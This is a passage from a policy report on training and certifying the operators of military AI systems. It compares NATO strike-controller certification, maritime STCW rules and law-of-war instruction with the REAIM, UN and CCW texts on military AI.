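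The American directive deals mainly with large changes. A weapon that needed senior approval needs it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved, and they then review the training again too. After smaller changes, the Department of Defense requires further software testing but no equivalent test for operators, only the periodic review of their training. The directive also calls for systems that engineers can reprogram quickly to correct unwanted behaviour. This is sensible for safety, but each quick correction may leave operators with an outdated understanding of the system.

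The AutoPractices Project comes closest to addressing the problem by recommending that instructors adapt their courses when the system, its interface, the surrounding technology or its purpose changes. It does not specify how big a change must be to require this, or whether operators may keep working in the meantime.

One workable rule would tie retraining to what the new tests find, not to the version number. If the outputs and the screen had not changed, a written notice would be enough. If testers found a new kind of failure, as with the buses, operators would take a half-day lesson with 20 practice cases before their next shift. If the aid moved to a new region or started to recognise new types of target, the old qualification would lapse and operators would repeat the full test. The testers should decide which case applies, since a supplier has a reason to call its changes minor.

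Even this could take a lot of time. A unit with 40 operators and monthly updates would spend about 1,900 hours a year on half-day lessons, or 4,000 on full tests. It could save time by accepting only two updates a year, but its operators would then work for months with faults that the supplier had already fixed, and security fixes often cannot wait. However, the AutoPractices experts point out that people can predict a stable interface more easily, and the Ministry of Defence warns that continuous software releases can be a problem for systems that people must depend on, because developers start writing the next release while still testing the last one.

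Training operators is even harder when a system keeps learning in the field, because no new version signals when to retrain them. The toolkit says such systems go through "tiny AI lifecycles" during use and recommends monitoring them more closely. A unit could requalify its operators whenever that monitoring shows a new pattern of errors. It could also switch off learning during operations and install what the system has learned as an ordinary update, although the system would then adapt more slowly to the enemy.

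The standby arrangement that contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown did not change Patriot's software, but it in effect gave the crews a new system to operate. A training file should therefore treat a new procedure as an update, just like a software change.

The rule would be hardest to follow in a war, when an update could arrive overnight and leave half the operators unqualified. A commander who is short of people will be tempted to waive the lesson, much as the Pentagon can waive its senior reviews. A better stopgap would be to pair each unqualified operator with a qualified one, or to have operators identify vehicles without the aid until they have taken the lesson. Operators can work unaided only if they have kept up the skill, which is a practical reason to follow the British advice and make crews practise without the AI.

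## Older international training rules: law-of-war instruction, strike controllers and ship crews

The American directive and the British JSP 936 each bind one country's forces, and no foreign government can check whether anyone follows them. But states have agreed on training rules before. Every army must teach its soldiers the law of war, NATO sets minimum training for the people on the ground who direct air strikes, and a shipping convention does the same for merchant ship crews. The three rules differ greatly in precision and enforcement.

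### Instruction in the law of war

All four Geneva Conventions of 1949 contain nearly the same article on instruction, which commits states, in peace and in war, to spread the convention's text as widely as possible and include its study in military training. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps states with this teaching, explains in *The Obligation to Disseminate International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that it is too late for an army to start teaching the law once a war has begun.

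Additional Protocol I of 1977 is more specific about who must know what. Article 83 requires the military authorities responsible for applying the law to be fully acquainted with the text. Article 87 makes commanders responsible for ensuring that their troops know their obligations. Article 82 requires states to provide legal advisers, who advise commanders on how to apply the law and what to teach. According to the ICRC's *Legal advisers armed forces factsheet*, states must make these advisers available "when necessary" and to commanders "at the appropriate level", which leaves each state considerable discretion.

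The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the Protocol. But unwritten customary law also binds states through their consistent practice. The ICRC's study of this law concludes in Rule 142 that every state and every party to a conflict must instruct its forces in IHL.

None of these provisions sets a number of hours, a syllabus or a test, and the ICRC accepts that states have considerable leeway in how they teach. Outside checking is even weaker, because no inspectors visit the courses. The ICRC keeps a public database of national measures and makes available some states' voluntary reports about themselves. An army that shows its recruits a film about the Geneva Conventions once a year could plausibly report that it complies.

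### Whether the duty already covers AI

The ICRC's account of the duty does not mention AI, so any answer must be inferred from the treaties' wording and purpose.

The case for including AI starts from that purpose. The ICRC says that instruction must be effective enough for the law to be followed in war, and recommends building the law into exercises, operational planning and rules of engagement. A targeting officer may know that attackers must verify their targets. But if the officer also believes, as some of Centcom's staff reportedly did, that Maven flags outdated intelligence, knowing the rule will not be enough to apply it.

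One argument against reading the general duty to include weapons training is that the articles require states to teach the law and do not mention equipment. States have also written separate training clauses for particular weapons. Under the CCW, the amended protocol on mines and booby-traps requires training that matches each person's duties, and the protocol on blinding lasers also has a training clause. These clauses would have been largely unnecessary if the general duty already covered such training.

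The narrower reading seems more convincing. A state that teaches its officers to verify targets, but tells them nothing about Maven, has probably met its duty of instruction. A better legal basis for requiring training on Maven is Article 57 of the Protocol. It obliges people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, which they can hardly do without knowing what their software leaves unchecked. But because Article 57 governs attacks, lawyers would normally apply it to a particular strike after the event, not to the officers' earlier training.

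### Strike controllers

A joint terminal attack controller works with troops on the ground, directs aircraft towards a target and clears the pilot to release weapons. Pilots often support soldiers from another country whom they have never met, so they need some assurance that the controller is competent.

NATO's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller Program* (2018) sets minimum training requirements for strike controllers. Participating countries agree to train all their controllers to this level and to accept one another's qualified controllers. The basic unit of training is a "control", in which the trainee directs at least one real or simulated aircraft in an attack on a ground target, though the aircraft does not have to drop anything.

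| Stage | NATO minimum |
|---|---|
| First certificate | 12 successful controls, at least six with live aircraft, and an evaluation |
| Staying qualified | 12 controls in the past 12 months, at least six with live aircraft, and no gap of more than six months |
| Repeat evaluation | Every 18 months |
| After a lapse | Work under an instructor until the controller has made up what is missing |
| After more than 24 months unqualified | Loss of the certificate, and refresher training to regain it |

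The first 12 controls must include one with live or training munitions, one in which the trainee marks the target with a laser, and two at night. The category minimums add up to 23, so a single control normally counts towards several categories. An instructor stands beside the trainee, ready to take over. Instructors need at least a year's experience as qualified controllers, and evaluators need a further year as instructors. A trainee who fails any task fails the whole evaluation.

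Two provisions address problems that also arise in AI training. A controller whose laser practice has expired needs supervision for laser attacks but can still direct night attacks alone if their night practice is current. A country that does not own the equipment for a task may teach the task in a classroom, but its controllers do not count as fully trained and cannot perform the task unsupervised until they have trained on the actual equipment.

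In war, a commander may still treat a deployed controller as qualified even if the controller cannot complete all the required practice. The exemption ends when the controller returns home.

NATO has since replaced the 2016 edition of *STANAG 3797*, the agreement behind the standard, with one dated 2024. But *The Importance of Accreditation of Training Programmes* (Turaj, Varecha and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2018 standard and describes the same six-month and 18-month limits.

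The United States and its partners have a parallel memorandum of agreement, which the U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) applies. It requires controllers to complete a full set of tasks every six months, including at least one control in which an aircraft releases real munitions. New controllers must come from a school that the agreement's steering committee has accredited.

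Outsiders inspect controllers' training, which is unusual among military specialists. Turaj and colleagues, of Slovakia's armed forces academy, explain that a country normally ratifies a NATO standard and writes it into its own regulations, and nobody checks that the two match. For controllers, a visiting team also compares the documents, sits in on a lesson or two, examines the simulator and equipment, and watches a practice attack with real aircraft. Turaj and colleagues count 23 NATO countries that have passed NATO's inspection, 16 of which have also passed the American-led committee's.

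One such visit to Italy took four days. According to the Italian Ministry of Defence's *NATO Formal Assessment Visit for National JTAC Program Certification*, the team observed a course for instructors and a joint exercise with F-35 jets, then proposed renewing the certification for three years and identified some of the school's methods as best practices. Inspections can therefore serve as a form of exchange, because the same people see training in many countries. Instructor courses are a more direct form of exchange. An American squadron runs one that USAFE-AFAFRICA, the US Air Force command for Europe and Africa, describes as a forum for trading tactics with partner countries.

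Countries accept all this because other countries then recognise their controllers. Only qualified controllers may direct strikes in NATO operations. Estonia's first accreditation took a "grueling" year, according to DVIDS's *146th Air Support Operations Squadron and Estonian JTACs strengthen partner nation capabilities*, an American military news report. Its controllers could then work with coalition forces as recognised specialists. Thailand is not a NATO member, but its air force hoped to join the memorandum within ten years so that other countries would recognise its programme, according to an American controller quoted from a military news release in Air Force Times' *Thailand almost has JTACs* (2019).

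The evidence that the system prevents mistakes is much weaker. Turaj and colleagues conclude that accreditation reduces departures from procedure and the risk of incidents, but they relied on five experts' scores of the strengths and weaknesses of Slovakia's own programme. They did not compare accident rates before and after accreditation, or between accredited and unaccredited countries. The scores are better evidence of the programme's practical difficulties. The experts rated the English-language requirement as its worst weakness, and a shortage of instructors and evaluators as one of its two biggest threats, tied with outdated technology.

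### Ship crews

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, oversees the 1978 International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW). According to *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code*, an IMO guide, a major revision in 1995 added a detailed code of the competences seafarers must have and required governments to send the IMO evidence that they were complying. The IMO reviews this evidence and publishes a list, known in shipping as the "white list", of the countries whose compliance it has confirmed.

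Under Article X of the convention and the related regulations, officials in a foreign port can also board a ship to inspect its crew's certificates. If they have clear grounds for doubt, such as a collision or erratic steering, they can assess whether the crew can keep a safe watch. They can detain a ship whose shortcomings make it dangerous, and ships from countries outside the convention get no easier treatment. Because a detained ship earns nothing, owners have a commercial reason to hire properly certified people.

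The list has worked less well. In *Communication of information in accordance with the 1978 STCW Convention, as amended* (2019), the IMO's secretariat pointed out that the convention requires a committee of member states to review the list and keep only countries that still qualify, which the committee had never done. The secretariat carried out the review itself and found that only 54 of the 129 listed countries would have stayed on the list.

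The United Kingdom, Norway and the Philippines were among those that would have dropped off the list, while Iran and North Korea would have stayed. The review tested whether governments had sent in their follow-up reports on time, not how well they trained their crews, and a country with excellent maritime colleges can report late. Still, for years a place on the list was poor evidence of a country's current practice.

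Governments still value a place on the IMO White List. In 2024 the Philippine maritime authority announced that the country remained on the list and had fully complied with the convention, as PortCalls reported in *PH remains in IMO White List*.

Forgery is another weakness. Amendments in 2010 strengthened the rules against fraudulent certificates, but officials were still finding such certificates more than a decade later. Fraud also affects endorsements, the documents by which one country recognises another's certificate. After reviewing cases from 2022 and 2023, the IMO's training sub-committee called fraudulent endorsements a serious problem for safety (*Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 10)*, 2024). Detected cases are a poor guide to the total because good forgeries go undetected.

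A year later the same sub-committee recognised that the oversight system was not sustainable in the long term and agreed to merge it with the IMO's audits of member states, according to the IMO's *Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping, 11th session (HTW 11)* (2025). By February 2026 delegates were discussing whether to put training experts on the audit teams and how to make the white list more robust, according to *IMO Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)* by DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships.

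The convention is also slow to change. The IMO ordered a new review in 2022, and its members have since identified more than 400 gaps, some involving automation and digital systems. They expect to consider the revised treaty in 2029 or 2030, about 20 years after the last big revision. Members have provisionally agreed that simulator training may replace up to three months of a new officer's time at sea, but according to The Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review*, they will not settle which simulators count until talks resume in spring 2027.

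### What could carry over to military AI

The people who wrote these rules had other purposes in mind, so the comparison below, and what it implies for military AI, is analysis.

| | Law-of-war instruction | Strike controllers | Ship crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | No set hours, syllabus or test | Counted practice, expiry dates, graded evaluations | Detailed competences and certificates |
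| Who checks | Each state checks itself | National evaluators and visiting allied teams | National authorities, the IMO and foreign ports |
| Reason to comply | Legal duty and reputation | Permission to direct allied aircraft | Access to ports and jobs at sea |
| Secrecy | Little, since the law is public | Public minimums, with inspections by allies | Little, since the skills are civilian |

NATO's way of counting recent practice is probably the most useful thing to copy. A norm for AI could require an operator to have reviewed a set number of cases with planted errors in the past year, on the current version of the system, with no gap longer than six months. NATO's partial lapse would suit software updates. For instance, after the update that made the fictional vehicle aid mistake buses for launchers, operators could lose only their qualification to confirm launchers until they had practised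 under an instructor. The provision on missing equipment would stop a country from counting a general AI course as training on a system its staff had never used.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle to this than it might seem. Anyone can read how many night attacks a NATO controller must practise, and an enemy learns very little from the number. States could likewise publish how many test cases their operators face and how often, while keeping the cases and the list of known failures secret.

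The numbers would be less comparable between countries for AI, however. Controlling a strike is much the same task in Estonia as in Italy because allied controllers follow common procedures, but twenty planted errors might be easy to spot on one country's AI system and nearly impossible to spot on another's. Allies that share a system could agree on a common test for it. A wider group could probably agree only on the form of the requirements, such as a minimum number of cases, the longest permitted gap and retraining after an update.

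Allied inspection could also carry over to military AI. A visiting team could watch operators work through an exercise with planted errors, much as the team in Italy watched a live attack. That would be far better evidence than a certificate, which can be forged, or a report from the operators' own government. Rivals are unlikely to admit such teams, and port inspection has no counterpart because foreign officials don't have the access to a targeting cell that they have to a merchant ship in dock.

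That leaves rival countries with written reports and perhaps a public list, and the IMO's experience suggests how to design such a list. A country stayed on the IMO's white list until a committee of governments acted to remove it, which the committee never did. A strike controller's qualification, by contrast, lapses unless the controller renews it. If places on a list for military AI expired automatically after, say, two years, governments would not have to make the awkward decision to remove a fellow member. The list could still reward countries just for filing paperwork on time, so renewal should require some evidence from tests or exercises.

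The incentives behind these older rules are the hardest part to reproduce for military AI. A strike controller needs other countries' aircraft and a merchant ship needs their ports, but an army can run its own software in its own headquarters without anyone's permission. The closest equivalent would be a coalition member refusing to strike targets that another member's staff had selected with AI unless those staff held a recognised qualification. This would give smaller allies a strong reason to train. It would put much less pressure on the strongest member, because the others can seldom refuse it, and none on a country that fights alone.

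The duty to teach the law of war has the weakest enforcement but by far the widest reach, since every state is a party to the Geneva Conventions. The most practical way to use it may be through the legal advisers who already advise commanders on what to teach. An adviser could recommend that the lesson on verifying targets include what the unit's own software does not verify. A commander could act on that without a new treaty, although nobody outside the unit would know whether it had happened.

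## Voluntary pledges and shared practice: the Political Declaration, the REAIM summits and the United Nations

Every state has a legal duty to teach its soldiers the law of war, but the treaties that impose this duty do not mention AI. Since 2023, dozens of governments have agreed in voluntary texts that people who use military AI need training on it. The United States launched one of these texts, and the REAIM summits have produced three more. The UN General Assembly has since taken up military AI more broadly.

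### The Political Declaration

The United States published the first version of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* on 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, and a revised version that November. Measure G of the revised version covers the training of "personnel who use or approve the use of military AI capabilities", which is meant to help them make "appropriate context-informed judgments" about using those systems and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

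The February version, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, covered the same people but stated only the first purpose. *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (Kahn, 2024) lists automation bias among the additions. Including it makes the measure more demanding, because people can understand a system's limits and still defer to it, as Skitka's students did.

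Other changes loosened the text. The February version called on states to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for military AI. In the November version, states need only "adopt and implement" them, and separately promise to release "appropriate information". The November version also dropped a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons and a line asking states to discuss how the practices should apply to their exports of military AI. That line was the only link between the training measure and the arms trade, which matters because a seller often holds the information that a foreign instructor needs.

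Outsiders cannot check whether an endorsing state trains anyone. Measure F requires documentation that "relevant defense personnel" can audit, and Steene and Jenks explain that this means a state's own personnel. Endorsements also never expire, so a government can stay on the list for years without doing anything, as countries did on the IMO's white list for ship crews.

The list of endorsing countries grew quickly at first, from 31 at the start of November 2023 to 49 by the following January, by Kahn's count. China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine were missing from the first list, according to DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*, which speculates that Israel and Ukraine stayed out because they were already using AI in their own wars. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that China was still absent when the total reached 45 in mid-November.

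In March 2024, the State Department hosted the first meeting of the endorsing states, which by then numbered 54. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) records 161 participants from 60 countries. They planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs. There seems to be no public record of anything the groups produced on training.

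The process stopped when the American administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a turn from multilateral leadership towards isolationism. It quotes the administration's complaint that "too many" international efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulations.

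American forces kept their training rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons predates the Declaration and still requires certified operators. But other countries lost the meetings where they could have asked how that certification works.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, and each summit has ended with a text that states may endorse. The three texts differ in what they ask for on training and exchange:

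| | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Military personnel who use AI | "Relevant personnel" | Operators and the chain of command |
| Aim | Understand the system, its limits and how far to rely on it | Understand, explain, trace and trust its output | Understand its capabilities and limits |
| Timing of training | None given | None given | Before operational use |
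| Exchange | Good practices, lessons learned, training courses | Consultations, case studies | Seminars, tabletop exercises, visits, regional centres |
| Endorsing states | 57 | 61 | 45 by July 2026 |
| United States and China | Both | United States only | Neither |

The REAIM (2023) Call to Action came close to naming automation bias nine months before the Declaration did. It recognised a need for training on "user interaction and reliance on the AI systems" and asked states to bear in mind that people have limited time and capacity for oversight. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports that 57 states joined the call and that Russia was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council not to join.

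RSIS (2025), a Singaporean research school, considers the Blueprint an improvement on the very broad Call to Action, but the Blueprint was arguably weaker on training. It listed "comprehensive training programs" only among subjects for further discussion (REAIM, 2024). It also called for personnel to be able to "trust" AI output, which is an odd goal on its own, since misplaced trust misled the radiologists in Dratsch's study. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 supporting states. According to Just Security, China stayed out mainly because of a passage on nuclear weapons.

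Between the second and third summits, GC REAIM, a Global Commission set up by the Dutch government, published its advice in *Responsible by Design* (2025). According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), states accepted two of its five core recommendations a few months later, those on law and human responsibility. They left out a treaty on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts to spread knowledge. The forum and the network would have given instructors from different countries somewhere to compare courses between summits. RSIS thinks states were wary of paying for new institutions.

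The third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, produced the most specific wording on training so far. The Pathways call for operators and their chain of command to receive "a structured training and familiarisation phase before operational use". An army that gave new users a targeting platform in the middle of a war and trained them afterwards would fall short of this. The Pathways also call for relevant personnel to take part in developing and testing systems, and for states to keep mechanisms for reporting incidents and lessons learned. But they do not specify a test, a minimum length of training or retraining after an update, and they present all the measures as invitations ("we invite").

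Fewer states accepted the invitation than before. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, 35 of the 85 countries present signed. By July, the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had grown to 45. It includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Pakistan and Ukraine. The United States, China, Russia, Israel, India, Poland and the three Baltic states are not on it.

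There are at least two explanations for the fall. Delegates cited in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said that tension between Washington and its European allies made some governments reluctant to sign anything. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) connects the notable absences to the more detailed text, but acknowledges that no government had officially explained its choice. States may return if politics kept them away, but if the detail did, a training norm with pass marks and refresher intervals would lose even more of them. The ten late signatures suggest that some governments needed more time.

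### The United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote. In Resolution 79/239, adopted in 2024, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and civil society and report on them. In his 2025 report, he recommended a dedicated, inclusive process on military AI.

The next resolution proposed only three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, with no mandate to negotiate. The Dutch delegate who presented it acknowledged that some countries were ready to move quickly while others were still working out national approaches, according to a United Nations transcript. The General Assembly's First Committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/58, with 167 votes in favour,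 five against and five abstentions, according to the United Nations record. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it.

The United States had supported the 2024 resolution. In its *Explanation of vote*, it now warned of a "global governance regime" that would put America's "warfighters" under central control, but it welcomed talks outside the UN with other countries. However, it had already let the Declaration's meetings lapse, and three months later it declined to sign the Pathways.

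The lopsided vote is weak evidence of support for training, since agreeing to a three-day meeting commits a government to almost nothing. The resolution may matter more for its scope. According to Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, it reaffirms that international law applies throughout a system's life, including its sale and procurement. It therefore covers the arms trade, which the revised Declaration had dropped. It also calls for stronger capacity-building, or help for states that lack the expertise, institutions or equipment to manage military AI.

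The exchanges took place in June 2026. Argüello, head of an Argentine foundation on global security, who spoke there on 16 June, found a growing view that cooperation must now produce things states can use, such as legal and technical toolkits and guidance for buyers.

### What states report and offer to share

*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, by Afina (UNIDIR, February 2026), is the broadest survey of national views. Afina attended five regional consultations in 2025, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, and summarised what participants said. The survey reports most views without naming the country, which probably made officials more candid but also means that nobody can use it to ask a particular government about its training.

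States reported, among other things, new national strategies, a framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy, and a unit that checks military AI for compliance with IHL. Their examples of skills development were more general and covered AI specialisation for technology graduates, national programmes in digital skills, and centres for public education. None of the good practices they described was a course for operators of a named system. Some states did call for clear procedures against automation bias, and non-governmental experts mentioned user training as one way to help soldiers comply with the law.

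General education is a reasonable start for a country with few specialists, because someone there must be able to understand a supplier's test report. But general education does not replace the system-specific training in measure G.

Survey participants described what Afina calls "success stories", such as "smart camps" for peacekeepers and AI for monitoring the sea, and saw value in sharing them. Some delegations wanted to compare how they conduct legal reviews of new weapons. Many from West Asia and the Middle East favoured a network of regional centres to exchange best practices. These offers are useful, but an instructor learns more from another army's failures than from its successes, and the survey's account of good practices includes no failures.

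The states that endorsed the Pathways have made the clearest public commitment to operator training. They also agreed to encourage exchanges of lessons learned, joint seminars and, where national security allows, visits to one another's facilities. Under the text, each state decides what it will contribute.

### Exchanges that have taken place

In 2020 the Pentagon created the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum for sharing best practice. Kahn counted 16 participating countries in a 2024 article and considered that too few. The article does not describe what the members have shared with one another. The Political Declaration was supposed to involve more countries, and it briefly did, with 54 endorsing states.

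At each of UNIDIR's consultations, state representatives, companies and researchers worked through a fictional scenario. They considered buying three kinds of AI system, for electronic warfare, reconnaissance by drone swarms and decision support, and ranked the assurances they would demand from a supplier. They then discussed how to respond when something went wrong. The exercise gives practice to buyers and crisis managers rather than operators, but buyers decide whether operators get a simulator or a list of known failures. UNIDIR also led sessions at the A Coruña summit on putting the principles into practice (UNIDIR, 2026).

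The most detailed product of any exchange is probably the set of model testing practices that CNAS published. Several are relevant to training. Test plans should explain how results will reach everyone who needs them, which ought to include instructors. Testers should check again for hazards before a system moves to a new setting. States should also publish parts of their testing methods and consider which practices could go into a legally or politically binding agreement.

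The experts who wrote the practices were academics and former officials. They could agree more easily because none of them was committing a government, but for the same reason no ministry has to follow the practices. CNAS's summary does not report that any ministry has adopted them.

None of these exchanges seems to have brought one country's instructors together with another country's operators, as NATO's inspections of strike controllers do. Two countries that have endorsed the Pathways and use the same system could arrange such a visit without a treaty.

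### States that buy their systems

Most of the states UNIDIR consulted expect to buy military AI from abroad. Their instructors then depend on the seller for information that a developing country's own engineers could not easily work out, such as what data the system was trained on and where it fails. A buyer also has reason to expect unfamiliar failures if the system was trained on another region's data. Participants told Afina that they wanted national rules requiring developers to transfer knowledge during and after a sale. They also asked who would pay for and deliver capacity-building while rich countries were cutting aid.

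Argüello argues that such help must go "beyond generic training" and that workshops are useful only if they leave a state better able to judge, buy, supervise and, if necessary, switch off a system. The nine capacities Argüello lists range from shared terminology and legal knowledge to incident response and the safe retirement of systems. Argüello reasons that a state can train its people and still depend on a supplier that changes the product remotely, answers to a foreign government or refuses to explain a failure. The state is then "importing dependency" while believing it has bought a capability.

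The policy brief ends with five questions to settle before signing a contract. They concern security and sovereignty in general, but each also affects what an instructor can teach:

| Argüello's question, shortened | What the answer means for training |
|---|---|
| Who controls updates and remote access? | Whether instructors hear of a new version before operators use it |
| Which foreign laws and orders bind the provider? | Whether another government can cut off updates, simulators or support |
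| Can the state audit, test and explain the system? | Whether instructors can find its failures and build practice cases |
| Who reports and investigates incidents? | Whether the lessons reach the buyer's operators |
| Can the state leave without losing capacity? | Whether its people can still do the work when the contract ends |

The first question is the most urgent for training. If a supplier installed an update overnight from another country, the buyer's operators could keep watching for old faults and miss new ones, like the operators of the fictional vehicle aid who had not learned about the buses. No course could prevent this, but a contract could, by requiring the supplier to give notice of updates and list the changes.

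Drawing on the nuclear industry's safety culture, Argüello asks that operators and commanders learn when not to rely on an output, how to report a failure and how to suspend a system, and insists that such a culture "can be trained". Argüello also suggests copying the industry's voluntary peer reviews, in which visiting experts examine one another's practices without necessarily learning secrets. The comparison has limits, as Argüello acknowledges, because it is harder for inspectors to confirm which version of a model is running than to weigh uranium.

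A harder problem is that Argüello wants states to be able to evaluate and supervise AI before anyone helps them obtain sensitive systems. This order is sensible in peacetime, but a government that expects an invasion will buy the systems first. Nine new capacities are also a lot to ask of a small defence ministry, which may have only a few people who understand AI.

Sharing the work would help with both. Argüello proposes model contract clauses, and a supplier would find these harder to refuse if many small buyers insisted on the same ones. Countries that own the same system could share information about its known failures and train on the same practice cases. An incident in one country would be directly relevant to the others, which is rarely true of the general lessons that states exchange at summits. Suppliers may object that this information is commercially secret, so buyers would need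 to secure the right to share it before they sign.

### Do voluntary pledges change anything?

As soon as the first summit ended, human rights experts and academics complained that the Call to Action was not binding and did not address dangers such as AI-guided drones, according to South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. *Artificial Urgency* contrasts the language of responsible AI with the use of targeting software in Gaza. Israel has not signed the Pathways or, as far as the early lists show, the Declaration, so the pledges did not cover its army.

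The United States did sign, and its record may be more damaging. It wrote measure G in 2023, yet three years later some Centcom personnel reportedly misunderstood what Maven did. Defenders can reply that the US government had lost interest in the Declaration by then, but a pledge that a change of government can end is a weak safeguard for a system that stays in service for decades.

It is also hard to credit the pledges with rules that predate them, such as the Pentagon's directive. Steene and Jenks trace another of the Declaration's measures, on unintended bias, to an existing Pentagon principle and note that it closely resembles a NATO one. Countries may endorse such texts because they already do most of what is in them. Britain issued JSP 936 a year after endorsing the Declaration, but the timing alone does not show that the endorsement led to it.

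Kahn replies that such measures work by accumulation. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union added a hotline, an agreement on incidents at sea and advance notice of large manoeuvres, each dealing with a small part of the same danger. Kahn saw the Declaration as only a beginning and wanted states to follow it with other agreements and a way to measure progress. The comparison is a fair argument for patience. However, a navy can see whether a rival's ship keeps its distance but not whether the rival's analysts have practised with planted errors, so pledges about training need some form of reporting to build the same confidence.

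Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that armed forces are already adopting AI and want to learn how to use it safely, while formal UN talks move at a "glacial pace". Without a forum, they argue, each force will write its own rules and miss what the others have learned. They therefore want middle powers to keep REAIM going without waiting for the United States or China, and to take over the capacity-building that the Declaration's members had begun. As of March 2026, nobody had announced a host for the next REAIM summit.

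UNIDIR offers some evidence that dialogue helps. Afina found that states had made tangible progress on strategies and policies since the 2024 consultations and attributes this partly to "sustained regional dialogue". That is plausible, but UNIDIR ran the dialogue, and governments that are buying AI would probably write strategies anyway. The progress also consists mainly of documents, and the survey has no figures on whether operators know their systems better.

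The states behind the Pathways could easily supply those figures. Each could publish every year the share of its operators and approving commanders who had passed a test on the current version of their system, and the average time since that test. Governments would be assessing their own personnel, and an easy test would inflate the results, so visiting teams from other endorsing states would need to observe some of the tests. If the share did not rise over several years, the critics' case would be much stronger than it is now.

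## Training clauses in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The United States, China and Russia did not sign the latest REAIM text, but all three take part in the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). A training norm probably has its best chance of becoming treaty law through those talks.

The talks cover fewer systems than the voluntary pledges. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to fit the draft's description of LAWS, but Lavender and Maven do not, because they leave the attack to people. Even a binding clause from Geneva would therefore not have covered the targeting staff in Gaza or at Centcom.

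The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its summary of the expert group's 2023 report includes operator training. From 2024 to 2026 the group had to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised during the talks.

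### Two clauses with different purposes

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, has five parts, which delegates call boxes. Training appears in two of them.

Box IV lists what states should do before they deploy LAWS and, where applicable, throughout a weapon's life. Under paragraph 4, they should ensure that its capabilities, limits and anticipated effects "are understood". They would do this partly through testing, including realistic simulations, and partly through "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" for operators and the responsible chain of command. The training depends on the testing, because instructors can teach only the limits that testers have found. Covering the weapon's whole life also gives states a basis for refresher courses and for retraining after updates, though the draft mentions neither.

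Under paragraph 3 of Box V, which deals with responsibility, states should provide understandable interfaces, instructions consistent with IHL, and training in both the instructions and the weapon's autonomous functions. The stated aims are to promote accountability and reduce the risk of "unintended engagements". Senior Pentagon officials review much the same three things under Directive 3000.09.

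Training helps accountability because it is hard to blame commanders fairly for a fault that nobody told them about. They cannot plead ignorance if the army taught them about the fault, but if it did not, more of the responsibility falls on whoever fielded the weapon. In the F/A-18 shootdown, a clause like this would have given investigators a reason to ask what the tactical director had learned about standby launchers before they recommended a reprimand. However, an army could misuse a training record to blame an operator for a bad design. Listing interfaces beside training offers some protection, since a state that supplied an unreadable screen would have fallen short however good its training was.

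Both clauses use "should", and neither sets a test, a number of hours or an interval. Box IV presents its measures as additional to states' "legal obligations", which implies that training is not one of them. In its *Box IV* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told delegates that it wanted that phrase deleted because it wants the text negotiated into a binding instrument.

Box III of the draft lists ways to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but does not mention training. The list includes a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, area, duration and number of engagements, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. The list is not exhaustive, so a state could add training. One item already depends on training, because it requires the people responsible for using the weapon to be able to anticipate and control its effects "adequately", which they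 can hardly do without knowing how the weapon fails.

Box IV covers automation bias in its own paragraph, separate from training. States may address this bias through design, staffing or courses, which is more consistent with the experiments than relying on courses alone.

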